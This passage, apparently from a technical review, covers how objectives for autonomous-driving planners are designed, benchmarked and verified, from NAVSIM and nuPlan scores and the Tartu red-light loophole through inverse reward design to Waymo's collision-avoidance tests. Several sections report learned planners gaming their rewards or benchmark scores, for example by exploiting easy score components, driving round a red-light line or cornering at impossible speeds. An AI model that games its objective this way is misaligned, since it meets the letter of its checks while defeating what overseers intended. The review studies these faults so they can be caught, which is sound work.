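DriveZero matches the human driver's total score because its greater progress offsets its lower safety scores, and DriveZero-Scale beats the human in the same way. The comparison is a little unfair to the planners, because the replayed traffic is the traffic the human driver actually avoided. Still, a higher total than the human's does not mean the planner is safer. Yang and colleagues warn that a planner can raise its combined score by exploiting an easy component, and recommend looking at each component separately.

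The first version rewards a planner for stopping at a red light or keeping to its own side of the road only when doing otherwise would lead to a predicted crash. It also doesn't directly check whether the car takes the correct turn, so *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds separate measures for that.

Benchmarks also contradict one another. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle. In nuPlan, running a red light can raise the score, because the benchmark ignores red lights, penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress. They also attribute 20 per cent of Gigaflow's infractions in CARLA to pedestrians and cyclists who dart into the road and don't react to the car. In their view, a planner could avoid those collisions only by drastically overfitting to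 that kind of scenario.

### Whether higher scores carry over to closed-loop driving

The best evidence that they do comes from nuPlan, where the car's actions affect what happens next. DriveRL, DriveZero's teacher policy, was trained with reinforcement learning on exact positions. On the standard scenarios, it scored 95.2 with non-reactive traffic and 94.3 with reactive traffic. On a harder set, it scored 90.0 and 89.2, while PDM-Closed dropped to 65.1 and 75.2. DriveRL's advantage was larger in the harder scenarios, although the other vehicles still replayed recordings or followed the Intelligent Driver Model.

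NAVSIM gives weaker evidence. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes NAVSIM's first version as largely saturated and notes that every test starts from a normal state the expert driver was in. The second version's hard set also moves the car away from the expert's path and renders new camera views, to test whether the planner recovers. In HUGSIM, the planner drives continuously. Besides Xiaomi's, the table includes UniAD, which learned by imitation, and DrivoR-Scale, which generates trajectories and scores them.

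| Planner | NAVSIM, first version | NAVSIM, hard set | HUGSIM score | HUGSIM route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | – | 32.7 | 45.9% |
| PDM-Closed | 89.1 | 56.6 | – | – |
| DrivoR-Scale | 94.6 | 54.6 | 38.1 | 46.4% |
| DriveZero | 94.8 | 51.5 | 39.4 | 53.9% |
| DriveZero-Scale | 95.3 | 57.1 | 46.6 | 54.5% |

The two NAVSIM versions use different formulas, so the drop in scores from one column to the next means little, but the ranking of the planners changes. PDM-Closed, which has the advantage of receiving the exact positions of other road users, is almost six points behind DriveZero on the first version and five points ahead on the hard set. *CLOVER* scored 94.5 on the first version and 48.3 on the hard set.

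DrivoR-Scale scores higher than UniAD on HUGSIM but completes hardly any more of the route. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out that HUGSIM inherited its score from NAVSIM and applies it to the planned trajectory, not the path the car drove. A planner that has learned to score well on NAVSIM may therefore score well on HUGSIM without driving much better. Xiaomi's planners improve on both score and route completion, which is more convincing evidence of better driving.

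Yang and colleagues list three planners with results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test of 220 short routes in CARLA. AutoVLA has the lowest NAVSIM score of the three, 89.1, but succeeds on the most Bench2Drive routes, 58 per cent. EvaDrive scores 94.9 and succeeds on 40 per cent, and DriveDPO scores 90.0 and succeeds on 31 per cent. Three planners are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in much more than how they were trained. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey with a wider comparison, concludes that NAVSIM-style scores can track closed-loop results better than distance from a human's path does. Some rankings still reverse, so the survey treats the scores as "proxy evidence".

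### Multiplying the terms of a reward

Some researchers have also used multiplication in rewards of their own design. Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, trained a planner for the truck maker Traton entirely on recorded drives. For each 0.1-second step, the reward is

reward = progress × area × centre × direction × speed × time to collision × comfort − penalties

Each factor is at most 1. The direction factor allows a heading error of up to 20 degrees, and the time-to-collision factor varies for times between 0.5 and 3 seconds. The penalties apply when the car is close to leaving the drivable area or colliding. If the car crashes or goes more than half a metre off the drivable area, the whole 3.2-second stretch gets −5.

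The comfort factor never falls below 0.5, and the others never fall below 0.1. Selim and colleagues chose this form so that poor driving reduces the reward for progress without making it negative. In a weighted sum, a car far off centre can lose more for its position than it gains by moving, in which case it does better to stop. With the product, a car waiting behind the parked van earns nothing, while passing the van earns something even if the lane-centre factor drops to 0.1. Faults compound, so a car with two factors at 0.5 keeps only a quarter of its reward for progress.

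But multiplication doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. If driving at the speed limit counts as 1 per step, 3.2 seconds of faultless driving earns a reward of about 27, more than five times the collision penalty. A car that drives well for that long and then crashes scores higher than one that stays parked, so this reward fails the same check as most of the rewards in the previous section.

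Learning from recordings adds another imperfect objective. The planner can't try a manoeuvre and see what happens, so it relies on a network called a critic to estimate the future reward. Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025), in *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, explain that the critic can badly overestimate the reward of manoeuvres missing from the data, and the planner then learns to choose them. They counter this by also training the planner to stay close to paths based on expert driving. Selim and colleagues use five critics and lower the estimate when the critics disagree. They also penalise trajectories that fit poorly with how the surrounding drivers moved in the recording, even if the trajectories look ordinary.

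Their results suggest that this last safeguard mattered more than the reward. These are average nuPlan scores for three versions of the same planner:

| Training | Standard set, non-reactive | Standard set, reactive | Hard set, non-reactive | Hard set, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 89.8 | 82.4 | 78.4 | 68.2 |
| With the reward | 89.4 | 83.4 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| With the reward and the safeguard | 91.3 | 84.3 | 78.3 | 72.9 |

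Optimising the reward alone barely changed most scores, and some of the differences are within the variation between checkpoints. The full system beat the other learned planners in the paper's comparison but is still behind PDM-Closed on the standard set. On InterPlan, it scored 62.7 overall, and Flow Planner, a learned planner without this reward, scored 61.8. But in scenes where the car has to nudge around an obstacle, it scored 51.8 and Flow Planner scored 73.0. The reward favours passing over waiting, so the penalty for unusual interactions may be holding the car back, although the lane-centre and direction factors also reduce the reward for each metre of such a manoeuvre. Selim and colleagues also tried the planner on a full-size truck on a snow-covered test track, but report only that it could follow, handle overtaking traffic and drive through curves.

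### Unfamiliar road users

A policy trained by self-play can also fit its training traffic too closely. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tests this on 1,000 highly interactive scenes from Waymo's recordings. The policy was trained with a reward for reaching the goal and penalties for crashing or leaving the road. It caused a collision in 0.5 per cent of scenes when copies of itself drove the other cars. The rate rose to 4.0 per cent among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, 4.6 per cent among cars that imitated people, and 21.2 per cent among replayed recordings of human drivers, which could not react to it.

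Over 100 billion training steps, the planner's collision rate stayed near zero when it drove among copies of itself. Among rule-based cars, the rate remained about ten times higher and did not steadily improve. Adding terms for comfort, lane position and heading widened the gap. The researchers credit Gigaflow's random reward weights with narrowing it, though this required a very large training run.

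They also trained a policy with random weights and then changed one setting at a time, which gives a rare direct measure of what each term does:

| Change | Result among rule-based cars |
|---|---|
| Collision weight cut from 3 to 0.3 | at-fault collisions rise from 3.7% to 4.9% |
| Time-to-collision penalty removed | at-fault collisions rise from 3.7% to 4.8% |
| Lane-centre term removed | average distance from the centreline rises from 42 to 47 cm |
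| Heading weight cut from 0.013 to 0.00025 | time out of line with the lane goes from 10.0% to 9.9% |

Cutting the heading weight by a factor of about 50 had no clear effect, probably because a car that makes progress and stays near the lane centre has to point along the lane anyway. For this policy, moderately wrong weights did limited damage. The red-light penalty's weight was large enough to deter crossing the line, but the line was in the wrong place.

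### Finding the faults and patching them

Defenders of this approach can say that the red-light loophole did no harm, because the Tartu team found it in simulation. The team proposed an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. It had already fixed an earlier exploit, in which cars took sharp bends at speeds that no real tyre could hold because the simulator did not limit grip. After the team added a limit, cars that entered a bend too fast ran wide. Each such repair makes the next policy better, and engineers can repeat the process many times before a car drives on a road.

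A patch that is too broad can cause new problems, though. If the new penalty applied to every car in the junction during a red light, it would also penalise cars that had crossed the line on green, and could teach them to rush. Sisask and colleagues can't yet use a reward term to fix a known fault with giving way at stop lines, because they have not found a general way to compute whether a car has given way. They suggest learning this from human driving.

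The larger limitation is that engineers fix only the faults they can see. The red-light loophole was found because CARLA defines a violation differently from the training reward. A car that went round the line had committed no violation under the reward's definition, and nuPlan would not have recorded one either. A second benchmark helps only if its definitions are independent, and often they are not. *Comfortably Stuck* notes that NAVSIM and Bench2Drive measure comfort with the same kind of thresholds, so a planner that exploits a flaw in those thresholds could score well for comfort on both.

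Watching recordings can reveal faults that no score measures, but the Tartu team chose most of its benchmark recordings because a test had flagged them. The Tartu reward does not penalise a car for passing a cyclist with 15 cm to spare, and such a pass is not an infraction in CARLA, so a review of infractions would never include it.

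## Can the objective itself be tested before deployment?

Engineers can also test an objective without letting it control a car. They can take pairs of trajectories where people agree which is better and check that the objective gives that one the better score. This would expose an objective that scores passing a cyclist at 15 cm the same as passing at one metre, a fault that a count of infractions can miss.

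Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare testing a planner's objective before deployment to a driving test. They look for a short list of questions that any planner can answer, with a guarantee about the planners that pass.

### When a planner counts as aligned

Suppose a person has a reward in mind, even if they couldn't write it down. For any situation s, let V*(s) be the highest total reward, by that person's standards, that any way of driving can expect from there on. Let V(s) be the total that the planner's own driving can expect. The planner is aligned to within ε if

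V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every situation s

If ε is zero, the planner always drives as well as the person's reward allows.

Nobody can check every situation, so Brown and colleagues assume that the planner is rational, meaning that it only takes actions that are best under its own objective. The test then needs to examine only that objective. The planner passes if every action that is best under its objective is also best under the person's, even if the two objectives have different weights.

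It isn't enough for the person's preferred driving to be one of the planner's best options. If all the weights are zero, every trajectory ties for best, including one into a wall. The preferred action therefore has to come out strictly ahead:

w · (feature totals after the best action − feature totals after a worse action) > 0

Here w is the planner's list of weights, and the feature totals are the expected amounts of each feature from that action onwards. Each such condition restricts the weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Any weights that lie in all the half-spaces produce only driving that the person would also rank best. Most of the conditions follow from others, so software can remove them, and the few that remain form the test.

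### A test for two weights

The parked-van example from the start can be turned into such a test. The cost is now

cost = lane weight × offset² + collision weight × exp(−gap / 0.5 m)

and the person's own weights are 1 for lane position and 5 for collision. The car faces two situations, and stopping is not an option in either.

In the narrow pass, the car can squeeze past the van or cross the centre line. The person prefers crossing. As before, this preference requires the collision weight to be more than 2.9 times the lane weight.

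In the wide pass, the gap to the van is 1.5 m when the car is centred. Moving over by half a metre adds 0.25 to the squared offset and takes 0.031 off the closeness term. The person prefers to stay centred, so the collision weight must be less than 7.9 times the lane weight.

On a graph with one weight on each axis, these two conditions leave a wedge with its point at zero. Two questions are enough to tell whether a planner's weights lie inside it:

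| Lane weight | Collision weight | Narrow pass | Wide pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | crosses the line | stays centred | pass |
| 10 | 40 | crosses the line | stays centred | pass |
| 1 | 2 | squeezes past | stays centred | fail |
| 1 | 20 | crosses the line | moves over | fail |
| 0 | 0 | tie | tie | fail |

The van that stuck only 20 cm into the lane would add nothing to this test, because moving over for it requires a ratio of at least 1.0, and any planner that passes the narrow-pass question already has a ratio above 2.9.

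The guarantee covers only the situations used in the calculation. If the gap is 1.2 m instead of 1.5 m, moving over by half a metre becomes the better choice only once the ratio reaches 4.4. A planner with weights of 10 and 40 has a ratio of 4, so it would stay centred where the person would move over, even though it passed the test.

Engineers can read the weights in a hand-written cost function and check them directly against the conditions. If the objective is learned, they can ask which of two trajectories it scores better, and Brown and colleagues prove that such questions can also verify exact alignment. Exact verification is impossible if a planner only shows what it would do next, because it might act differently the next time.

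They also prove that two test environments are enough to verify alignment across infinitely many others with the same states and reward. But the tester must be able to construct any environment and see the planner's best action in every state, which nobody can do for a car.

### Results in a driving simulator

Brown and colleagues tried the method in the three-lane simulator that much preference-learning research uses. They gave a simulated person random reward weights and collected up to 100 of its choices between trajectories. They then removed duplicate questions, questions whose two trajectories differed in reward by less than ε, and questions whose answers followed from those to other questions.

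The best tests classified every candidate objective correctly, and one of them needed only six of the original 100 questions. Using more than 50 answers from the simulated person helped little. An objective counted as aligned if its answers matched the simulated person's on all the remaining questions from a pool of more than 1,000. The result therefore shows that six questions can replace a very long questionnaire, but it doesn't show that the objectives that passed would drive well.

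A pilot study with real preferences went much worse. The researchers answered the questions themselves, using a set of objectives chosen so that about half were good. The best test classified 72 per cent of them correctly. The researchers counted an objective as good if its best trajectory looked reasonable, but they call this procedure unjustified because it ignores situations that a reasonable driver rarely reaches.

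They plot the two kinds of error, rejecting good objectives and passing bad ones, separately. For a car, the kind of error matters more than the total. Raising ε removes questions, so more good and bad objectives pass. Accuracy peaked where most of the good objectives passed. If 90 per cent of them did, an overall accuracy of 72 per cent would mean that 46 per cent of the bad ones passed too.

The questions can also be too strict. Many compare two mediocre trajectories, but a planner that always picks the best trajectory never needs to rank the mediocre ones correctly.

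### Treating the written objective as evidence

A test of this kind needs someone's preferences to compare the objective with. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start instead from the objective that the engineer has already written. They treat it as evidence about what the engineer wanted, and the strength of that evidence depends on where the engineer tried it out:

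P(written objective | intended objective) ∝ exp(β × intended reward of the resulting behaviour in the test situations)

Engineers are likely to write objectives that lead to good behaviour in the situations they test. The constant β represents their assumed skill at this. The software then works backwards from the written objective to a range of objectives that the engineers might have intended.

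Suppose an engineer tests a planner only on the parked van, sees it cross the centre line as intended and leaves the weight k at 10. Any k between 2.9 and 21.4 would also have made the car cross. The table gives equal prior probability to four intended values, sets β to 1, and assumes that the engineer could equally easily have written an objective that made the car squeeze past, cross or wait.

| Intended k | Chance of writing an objective that crosses the line | Belief afterwards |
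|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 12% |
| 5 | 72% | 36% |
| 10 | 82% | 40% |
| 30 | 24% | 12% |

The engineer wrote 10, but the software assigns almost as much probability to 5. Trusting the engineer more, by raising β to 2, hardly changes this. The probabilities of 1 and 30 each drop below 5 per cent, while those of 5 and 10 end up at 45 and 46 per cent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues demonstrate inverse reward design with a robot on a grid. Its designer rewards it for reaching a target and for preferring dirt to grass, but doesn't consider lava because the training map has none. On a new map with lava, a robot that follows the written reward drives straight through it. Inverse reward design treats the reward for lava as uncertain because the training map gave no information about it, so a cautious planner goes around the lava.

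A car could use the same reasoning for a road surface or type of vehicle that its engineers never tested. But avoiding everything unfamiliar is harder in traffic than on a grid, because a car that stops each time blocks the road and may be hit from behind.

Engineers can reduce the uncertainty by providing more evidence. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a designer writes a separate reward for each environment and the method then combines them, which made the task easier and the results better. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) ask the designer to choose between reward functions that the software selects. In their example, the designer of a flight-booking program penalizes stopovers but forgets to penalize overnight flights, because the stopover penalty alone is enough for the program to pick the best flight in training.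 Asking the designer to choose between two imperfect rewards then reveals the missing penalty. The paper tests the method only with simulated designers, on flight booking and grid navigation.

### Finding the situations that expose a flaw

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) applies this idea to driving. After the designer writes an objective, the software proposes a new road situation in which that objective may fail, and the designer revises it. The probability model is the same as before, except that it adds up the intended reward over all the situations seen so far.

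The software proposes the situation that should most reduce uncertainty about the intended weights. In the van example, another narrow pass would do little to distinguish a k of 5 from a k of 10, because the car crosses the line with either. The wide pass looks easier but is more useful, because the car stays centred when k is 5 and moves over when k is 10.

The test task was to merge into the leftmost lane of a three-lane highway with two other cars and two traffic cones. The other cars kept a constant speed. The objective was a weighted sum of six features:

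| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Speed | squared difference from the target speed |
| Control | squared steering and acceleration |
| Lane | closeness to the centre of the target lane |
| Car | closeness to other cars |
| Obstacle | closeness to traffic cones |
| Fence | distance beyond the edge of the road |

It has no heading term. The car's heading affects its path, but not its score directly.

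By varying the starting positions, He and Dragan created 274,000 situations for development and a separate set of 91,000 to represent deployment. In each round, their software took four minutes to compare 64 random candidates from the development set.

The first test used simulated designers whose intended weights were known. Over nine rounds, the method recovered better objectives than proposing random situations or the most crowded ones did (p < 0.05). Crowded situations were often repetitive, and earlier versions of the objective already handled them. In one of the revealing situations, the planner crashed on a fairly empty road with only two other cars.

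Then 14 robotics experts from the researchers' university wrote objectives over four rounds, producing 36 designs. He and Dragan had no true objective to compare these with, so they counted seven kinds of violation: driving too fast, driving too slowly, braking or steering uncomfortably hard, hitting a car, hitting a cone, leaving the road and entering the wrong lane. Objectives designed with their method caused the fewest violations on average in the deployment situations.

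Some of the proposed situations exposed faults that none of the seven rules covers. In several that the experts rated as clear failures, the car narrowly avoided a collision, and a search for rule violations would have missed these cases. Finding such faults is an advantage over the benchmark reviews in the previous section, but the experts still had to watch the trajectories and notice what was wrong.

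The deployment set was easier than a real road would be. It used the same highway, with the other cars starting within a narrower range of positions, so the development set already covered the kinds of situations in it. He and Dragan acknowledge that the car can still fail in unexpected ways if deployment differs drastically from development.

### When a feature has the wrong shape

The methods so far adjust or check the weights, but a feature can also be wrong. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, found this when they tested an objective, inferred from human driving, that a planner used to predict how nearby drivers would react. The objective had four features: speed, lane keeping, staying on the road and avoiding collisions.

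They used drone recordings of German highways, which contained 5,581 suitable lane changes to the left. For each one, they inferred the driver's weights by inverse reinforcement learning, put a simulated driver with those weights in the same starting position and compared what happened. The simulated driver knew exactly where all the other cars would go. The fitting failed for 2,302 of the lane changes. The other 3,279 gave these results:

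| Outcome | Human drivers | Simulated drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane | 100% | 40.2% |
| Hit another vehicle | 0% | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car ahead | 0% | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 0% | 15.0% |

Siebinga and colleagues trace many of the collisions to the shape of the collision feature. It is a bell-shaped penalty based on the distance between the centres of two cars, with separate widths for the sideways and lengthwise directions. They tried 36 combinations of constants on 15 of the lane changes, and a sideways width of 1.4 m worked best. With that width, about 95 per cent of the sideways effect lies within 2.8 m.

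On a road with 4 m lanes, the centres of two cars driving side by side in the middle of their lanes are 4 m apart. One car has to move 1.2 m towards the other before the penalty begins to matter. If the cars are 2 m wide, the side of that car is then already 20 cm over the lane line. This is a calculation from the chosen width, not something Siebinga and colleagues observed, but it shows that a plausible formula can contain a strange assumption that is easy to miss.

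The penalty extends much further lengthwise. A car 15 m ahead or behind still counts for more than half as much as one directly alongside, even if it is pulling away. Drivers who overtake in moderately heavy traffic often come this close to other cars, so fitting their behaviour requires a low collision weight. With that weight, the simulated driver stays in its lane, because changing lanes still adds some penalty, and runs into the car ahead.

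Checking the weights alone would not reveal the cause. The low collision weight fits the recorded driving as well as the features allow, and raising it would make the lane change even harder to explain. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that changing the size or shape of a distance-based feature won't solve the problem and suggest using time to collision instead.

The planner looked only 0.2 seconds ahead, though, or about 6 m at highway speed. This short horizon, rather than the features, may have caused some of the failures, and the study did not test a longer one. Its method is still a useful check on any inferred objective, because an objective that can't reproduce the manoeuvre it was fitted to, even with perfect predictions of the traffic, is unlikely to do better elsewhere.

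### Comparing objectives directly

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, a measure of the distance between two objectives that doesn't require training a policy. It ignores differences that can't change the best behaviour, such as doubling every weight. If the distance is small, a planner that optimizes one objective will do nearly as well under the other as the best possible planner.

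*STARC* (2023) proposes a family of distances that track the worst-case loss more closely in experiments. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) argues that the most accurate of these require a lot of computation because they involve calculating how well a policy performs, which direct comparison was meant to avoid.

All these distances need a correct objective as a reference, and nobody has one for driving. The trajectory alignment coefficient needs only a person's preferences, and measures how closely an objective's ranking of trajectories matches that person's. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports that the coefficient helped people design rewards, although they still went through 40 versions.

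The coefficient also needs many human preferences. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study of a racing game, found that the coefficient needed about 100 preferences before it could predict clearly better than chance which trained driving agents people would prefer. The study's main experiments collected at most 40.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient to compare learned rewards with a known correct one, and lists as an advantage that the coefficient considers all trajectories rather than just the highest-ranked. This can be misleading for a planner. If an objective ranks 100 trajectories correctly except that it puts the worst one first, it agrees with the correct ranking on 98 per cent of pairs, but a planner that picks the highest-ranked trajectory will pick the worst one.

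### Checking a benchmark score against people

The most relevant recent tests for driving examine the score from NAVSIM's second version. According to *Drive-JEPA* (2026), lane keeping has a weight of 2 in the averaged part of this score, and progress has a weight of 5. Song, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *DriveCritic* that a trajectory gets zero for lane keeping if the car is more than 0.5 m off centre for over two seconds, and full marks otherwise. A car that must break this rule to pass an obstacle therefore needs an extra 0.4 in its progress score, which runs from 0 to 1, to offset the lost lane-keeping marks.

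Trained human drivers scored only 0.87 for both lane keeping and progress on the test recordings, but almost perfectly on safety. Song and colleagues collected 663 pairs of paths, each made up of the human's path and an alternative, in which one path was better on lane keeping and the other on progress. The paper's main author, who judged all the pairs alone, rated the human's path better in 608 of them, sometimes because the driver left the lane centre to get past something and sometimes because the driver stayed in lane and went more slowly. A fixed weighting of lane keeping against progress can't fit both kinds of case.

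In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a larger set of judgements, asking people whether 10,732 segments of human driving were reasonable. They divided the segments into 33,577 two-second samples. In a test set of 1,083 samples, the NAVSIM score ranked a reasonable sample above an unreasonable one 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This figure understates how well the score works in general, because the researchers picked driving that had scored badly.

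Their alternative keeps the same rules but uses an AI model to decide which ones apply, so that lane keeping doesn't count when the car has to move around an obstacle. This raised the figure to 79 per cent, but it also makes the score depend on how the model interprets the scene.

### Knowing when there are enough demonstrations

Engineers also want to know whether the recordings used to learn an objective were sufficient. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a robot that considers many objectives consistent with the demonstrations it has received and estimates how much reward it might be losing under the less favourable ones. It stops requesting demonstrations when it can estimate with high confidence that this loss is small enough. In a user study, the robots reached the performance people had asked for without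 perfect demonstrations.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proves a related result for imperfect drivers. If each objective that would lose more than a chosen amount can be ruled out by at least one demonstrator's behaviour, then a finite number of demonstrators can rule out all such objectives. The theorem doesn't give that number. Also, recordings of a careful driver rarely rule out a collision weight that is somewhat too low.

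No published study appears to have used any of these methods to verify the objective of a planner that drives on public roads. *Driving with Style* (2019) comes closest, inferring a planner's weights from human driving. Those weights did better than weights tuned by experts, including in real-world tests. But the tests evaluated the resulting driving, not whether the objective would be right in other situations.

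### Features that nobody wrote down

The main objection to testing an objective is that the test can certify weights only over the features it is given. Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumptions are that the features are shared and that the objective is a weighted sum of them. In the example with two weights, a planner with weights of 1 and 5 passes, but it crosses the centre line to get round the van even if the road bends out of sight just ahead, because neither feature measures how far the car can see.

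Brown and colleagues reply that features can be as complex as necessary and can even come from a neural network. They add that a test may still be useful when the features only approximate what people care about, but their 72 per cent result only weakly supports this.

The proposed situations are meant to reveal missing features. If a designer sees the car cross the line before a blind bend, and no choice of weights corrects this without making the driving worse elsewhere, the objective needs another feature. When the designer adds one, He and Dragan's method uses all the earlier objectives to recalculate the range of plausible weights with the new feature included.

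People's answers can also reveal the gap. Suppose someone prefers crossing the line on a straight road but squeezing past before a bend. The offsets and gaps are identical in the two cases, so one answer requires a ratio above 2.9 and the other a ratio below it. No weights satisfy both, so either the person was inconsistent or a feature is missing. The failed fits in Siebinga and colleagues' study may be a similar sign. In most of them, the software seemed to be moving toward rewarding drivers for missing their preferred speed, which suggests that the speed feature was wrong.

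But the software's search doesn't favor the bend, because it looks for situations where the plausible weights lead to different driving. Every planner that passed the two-question test crosses the line before the bend just as it does on a straight road, so the bend doesn't help distinguish the weights any further. The software also can't propose a bend if the simulator contains only straight roads, as in He and Dragan's highway. Someone has to think of limited visibility first, or come across it while testing the car.

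## Testing the driving instead: simulation, road miles and the safety case

Companies and regulators mostly judge how a car drives, whatever objective produced the driving. The weights in an objective affect safety only through what the car does, and a car with well-chosen weights can still hit a cyclist it fails to detect. A driving test covers perception, prediction, planning and braking together. It also works on learned planners whose objectives nobody can read, and it lets regulators hold every company to the same standard. The main difficulty is that serious crashes are rare, so even a long record without one is weak evidence that the car is safe.

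### How many miles without a death

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a company wants to show that its cars do better. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ exp(−r × n)

For 95 per cent confidence, n has to be so large that cars as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

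exp(−r × n) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3.0 / r

With r at 1.09 per 100 million miles, the required distance is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover it.

A single death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even cars that are 20 per cent safer than human drivers have only a 9 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. They would need about 6 billion miles to have an even chance of proving that they are safer.

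In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. They estimated that the fleets of the time would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive enough miles. At the pace above, 5,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in three months, but putting that many driverless cars on the road would already amount to deploying them.

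Minor crashes are common enough to measure sooner. American drivers average one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, so about 2.5 million km without one would show that a planner crashes less often. But a planner can have fewer minor crashes than human drivers and still take too much risk in the rare situations that lead to deaths.

### Whether old miles still count

The calculation also assumes that the death rate stays the same, but the rate may change if engineers change the objective. Suppose a company with 100 cars changes its weights every six weeks and starts counting again each time. Each version then drives about 2.5 million miles. Driving that distance without a death shows only that the rate is below about 120 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly 110 times the human rate.

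Resetting the mile count to zero after every change is too strict, because most of the driving stays the same, but it is hard to tell which miles still count. In the parked-van example, raising k from 5 to 10 changes the driving only at the wide pass, where the car now moves half a metre towards the oncoming lane. The old miles provide no evidence about how safe that move is.

Engineers can look for such changes by running the new software on recorded drives, which Waymo calls simulated deployment. This shows where the two versions behave differently, but engineers still have to find out whether the new behaviour is safer.

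### Building a test from scenarios

Scenario-based testing saves miles by going straight to situations where a crash is likely. A common one is the cut-in. In this invented example, the self-driving car is doing 20 m/s when another car, doing a steady 15 m/s, moves into its lane. To avoid a collision, the self-driving car needs a gap of at least

gap = 5 m/s × response time + (5 m/s)² / (2 × braking)

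An attentive driver who responds in 1 second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 7.1 m to stop. Planners A and B both respond in 0.3 seconds, but their objectives put different weights on comfort. A brakes at 3 m/s² and needs 5.7 m, while B brakes at 2 m/s² and needs 7.8 m.

| Gap at the cut-in | Attentive person | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 m | crashes | crashes | crashes |
| 6.5 m | crashes | avoids it | crashes |
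| 7.5 m | avoids it | avoids it | crashes |
| 8.5 m | avoids it | avoids it | avoids it |

B is worse than the person, but the difference shows only at gaps between 7.1 and 7.8 m. A test with thousands of easy or impossible cut-ins would miss the fault.

Testers can also vary quantities other than the gap, such as the two speeds and the grip of the road. Six quantities with ten values each would give a million versions of one cut-in. Testers call this parameter explosion, and because of it they have to choose representative cases.

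### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo chose its test cases before it started driverless rides in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The tests cover emergencies that another road user starts.

The engineers first list combinations of road user, manoeuvre, road layout, and starting and ending position, which can be within a lane, across lanes or off the road. These combinations include cut-ins, cars drifting out of their lane, and many other conflicts. The engineers then remove combinations that cannot lead to a conflict or cannot occur in the service area, and add complications such as a parked lorry that blocks the view. They use crash records to help find missing types of conflict, and recordings of human driving to set realistic speeds.

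Most of the scenarios began as recordings from a test track, where drivers acted out each conflict at a safe distance. Engineers can then change the positions and speeds in simulation to make a crash more likely. They create a scenario entirely by computer when staging it would be too dangerous or impractical.

Waymo already had scenarios from its service in suburban Chandler, Arizona, but it needed new ones for San Francisco, where its test cars were 50 times more likely to encounter more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds. Its engineers added scenarios with people breaking out of a crowd, scooter riders suddenly leaving a crosswalk, and a person jumping from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

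Waymo compares the car with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and watching the conflict as it begins. No real driver is always this attentive, because everyone looks away sometimes. The model's response time is based on measurements of real drivers and is longer when the surprising event unfolds more slowly. Waymo simulates the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, then counts only the best outcome, an advantage that no person has. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent.

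The car has to do at least as well as this model at avoiding both collisions and serious injury events. A collision with another vehicle counts as a serious injury event if it has at least a 5 per cent chance of seriously injuring someone. The threshold is 1.5 per cent for child pedestrians and 10 per cent for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo can make the comparison stricter by shortening the model's response time, and it uses a model that responds faster for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists.

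The car must pass each of 35 groups of similar scenarios separately, so good results with cut-ins cannot make up for bad ones with pedestrians. To check that a group contains useful cases, the engineers vary the model's response time. If this doesn't significantly change how often the model crashes, they add scenarios.

The San Francisco and Phoenix test had more than 13,000 scenarios, of which 48 per cent involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Kusano and colleagues report that the car passed on both counts, but give no collision totals. They also describe three checks on the test itself:

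- **Coverage:** They reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a safety driver had taken over from the car. The scenario list did not cover 106 of them, or 25 per cent. In 46 of these, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unusual way.
- **Repeatability:** They ran the whole test about ten times with the same software. Collision results for a group rarely changed by more than 1.5 per cent of its scenarios.
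- **Realism:** They repeated about 70 scenarios on a test track with soft dummies. The simulator had to produce at least as many collisions as the track did.

### What a collision count leaves out

In one group of scenarios, with pedestrians crossing in front of the car, a new software release had more simulated collisions than the previous one. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Kusano and colleagues considered the new version more cautious and accepted it, since it still met the standard. The collision count did not reflect this difference because it treats a very close pass as a complete success, so people had to look at the individual scenarios to see it.

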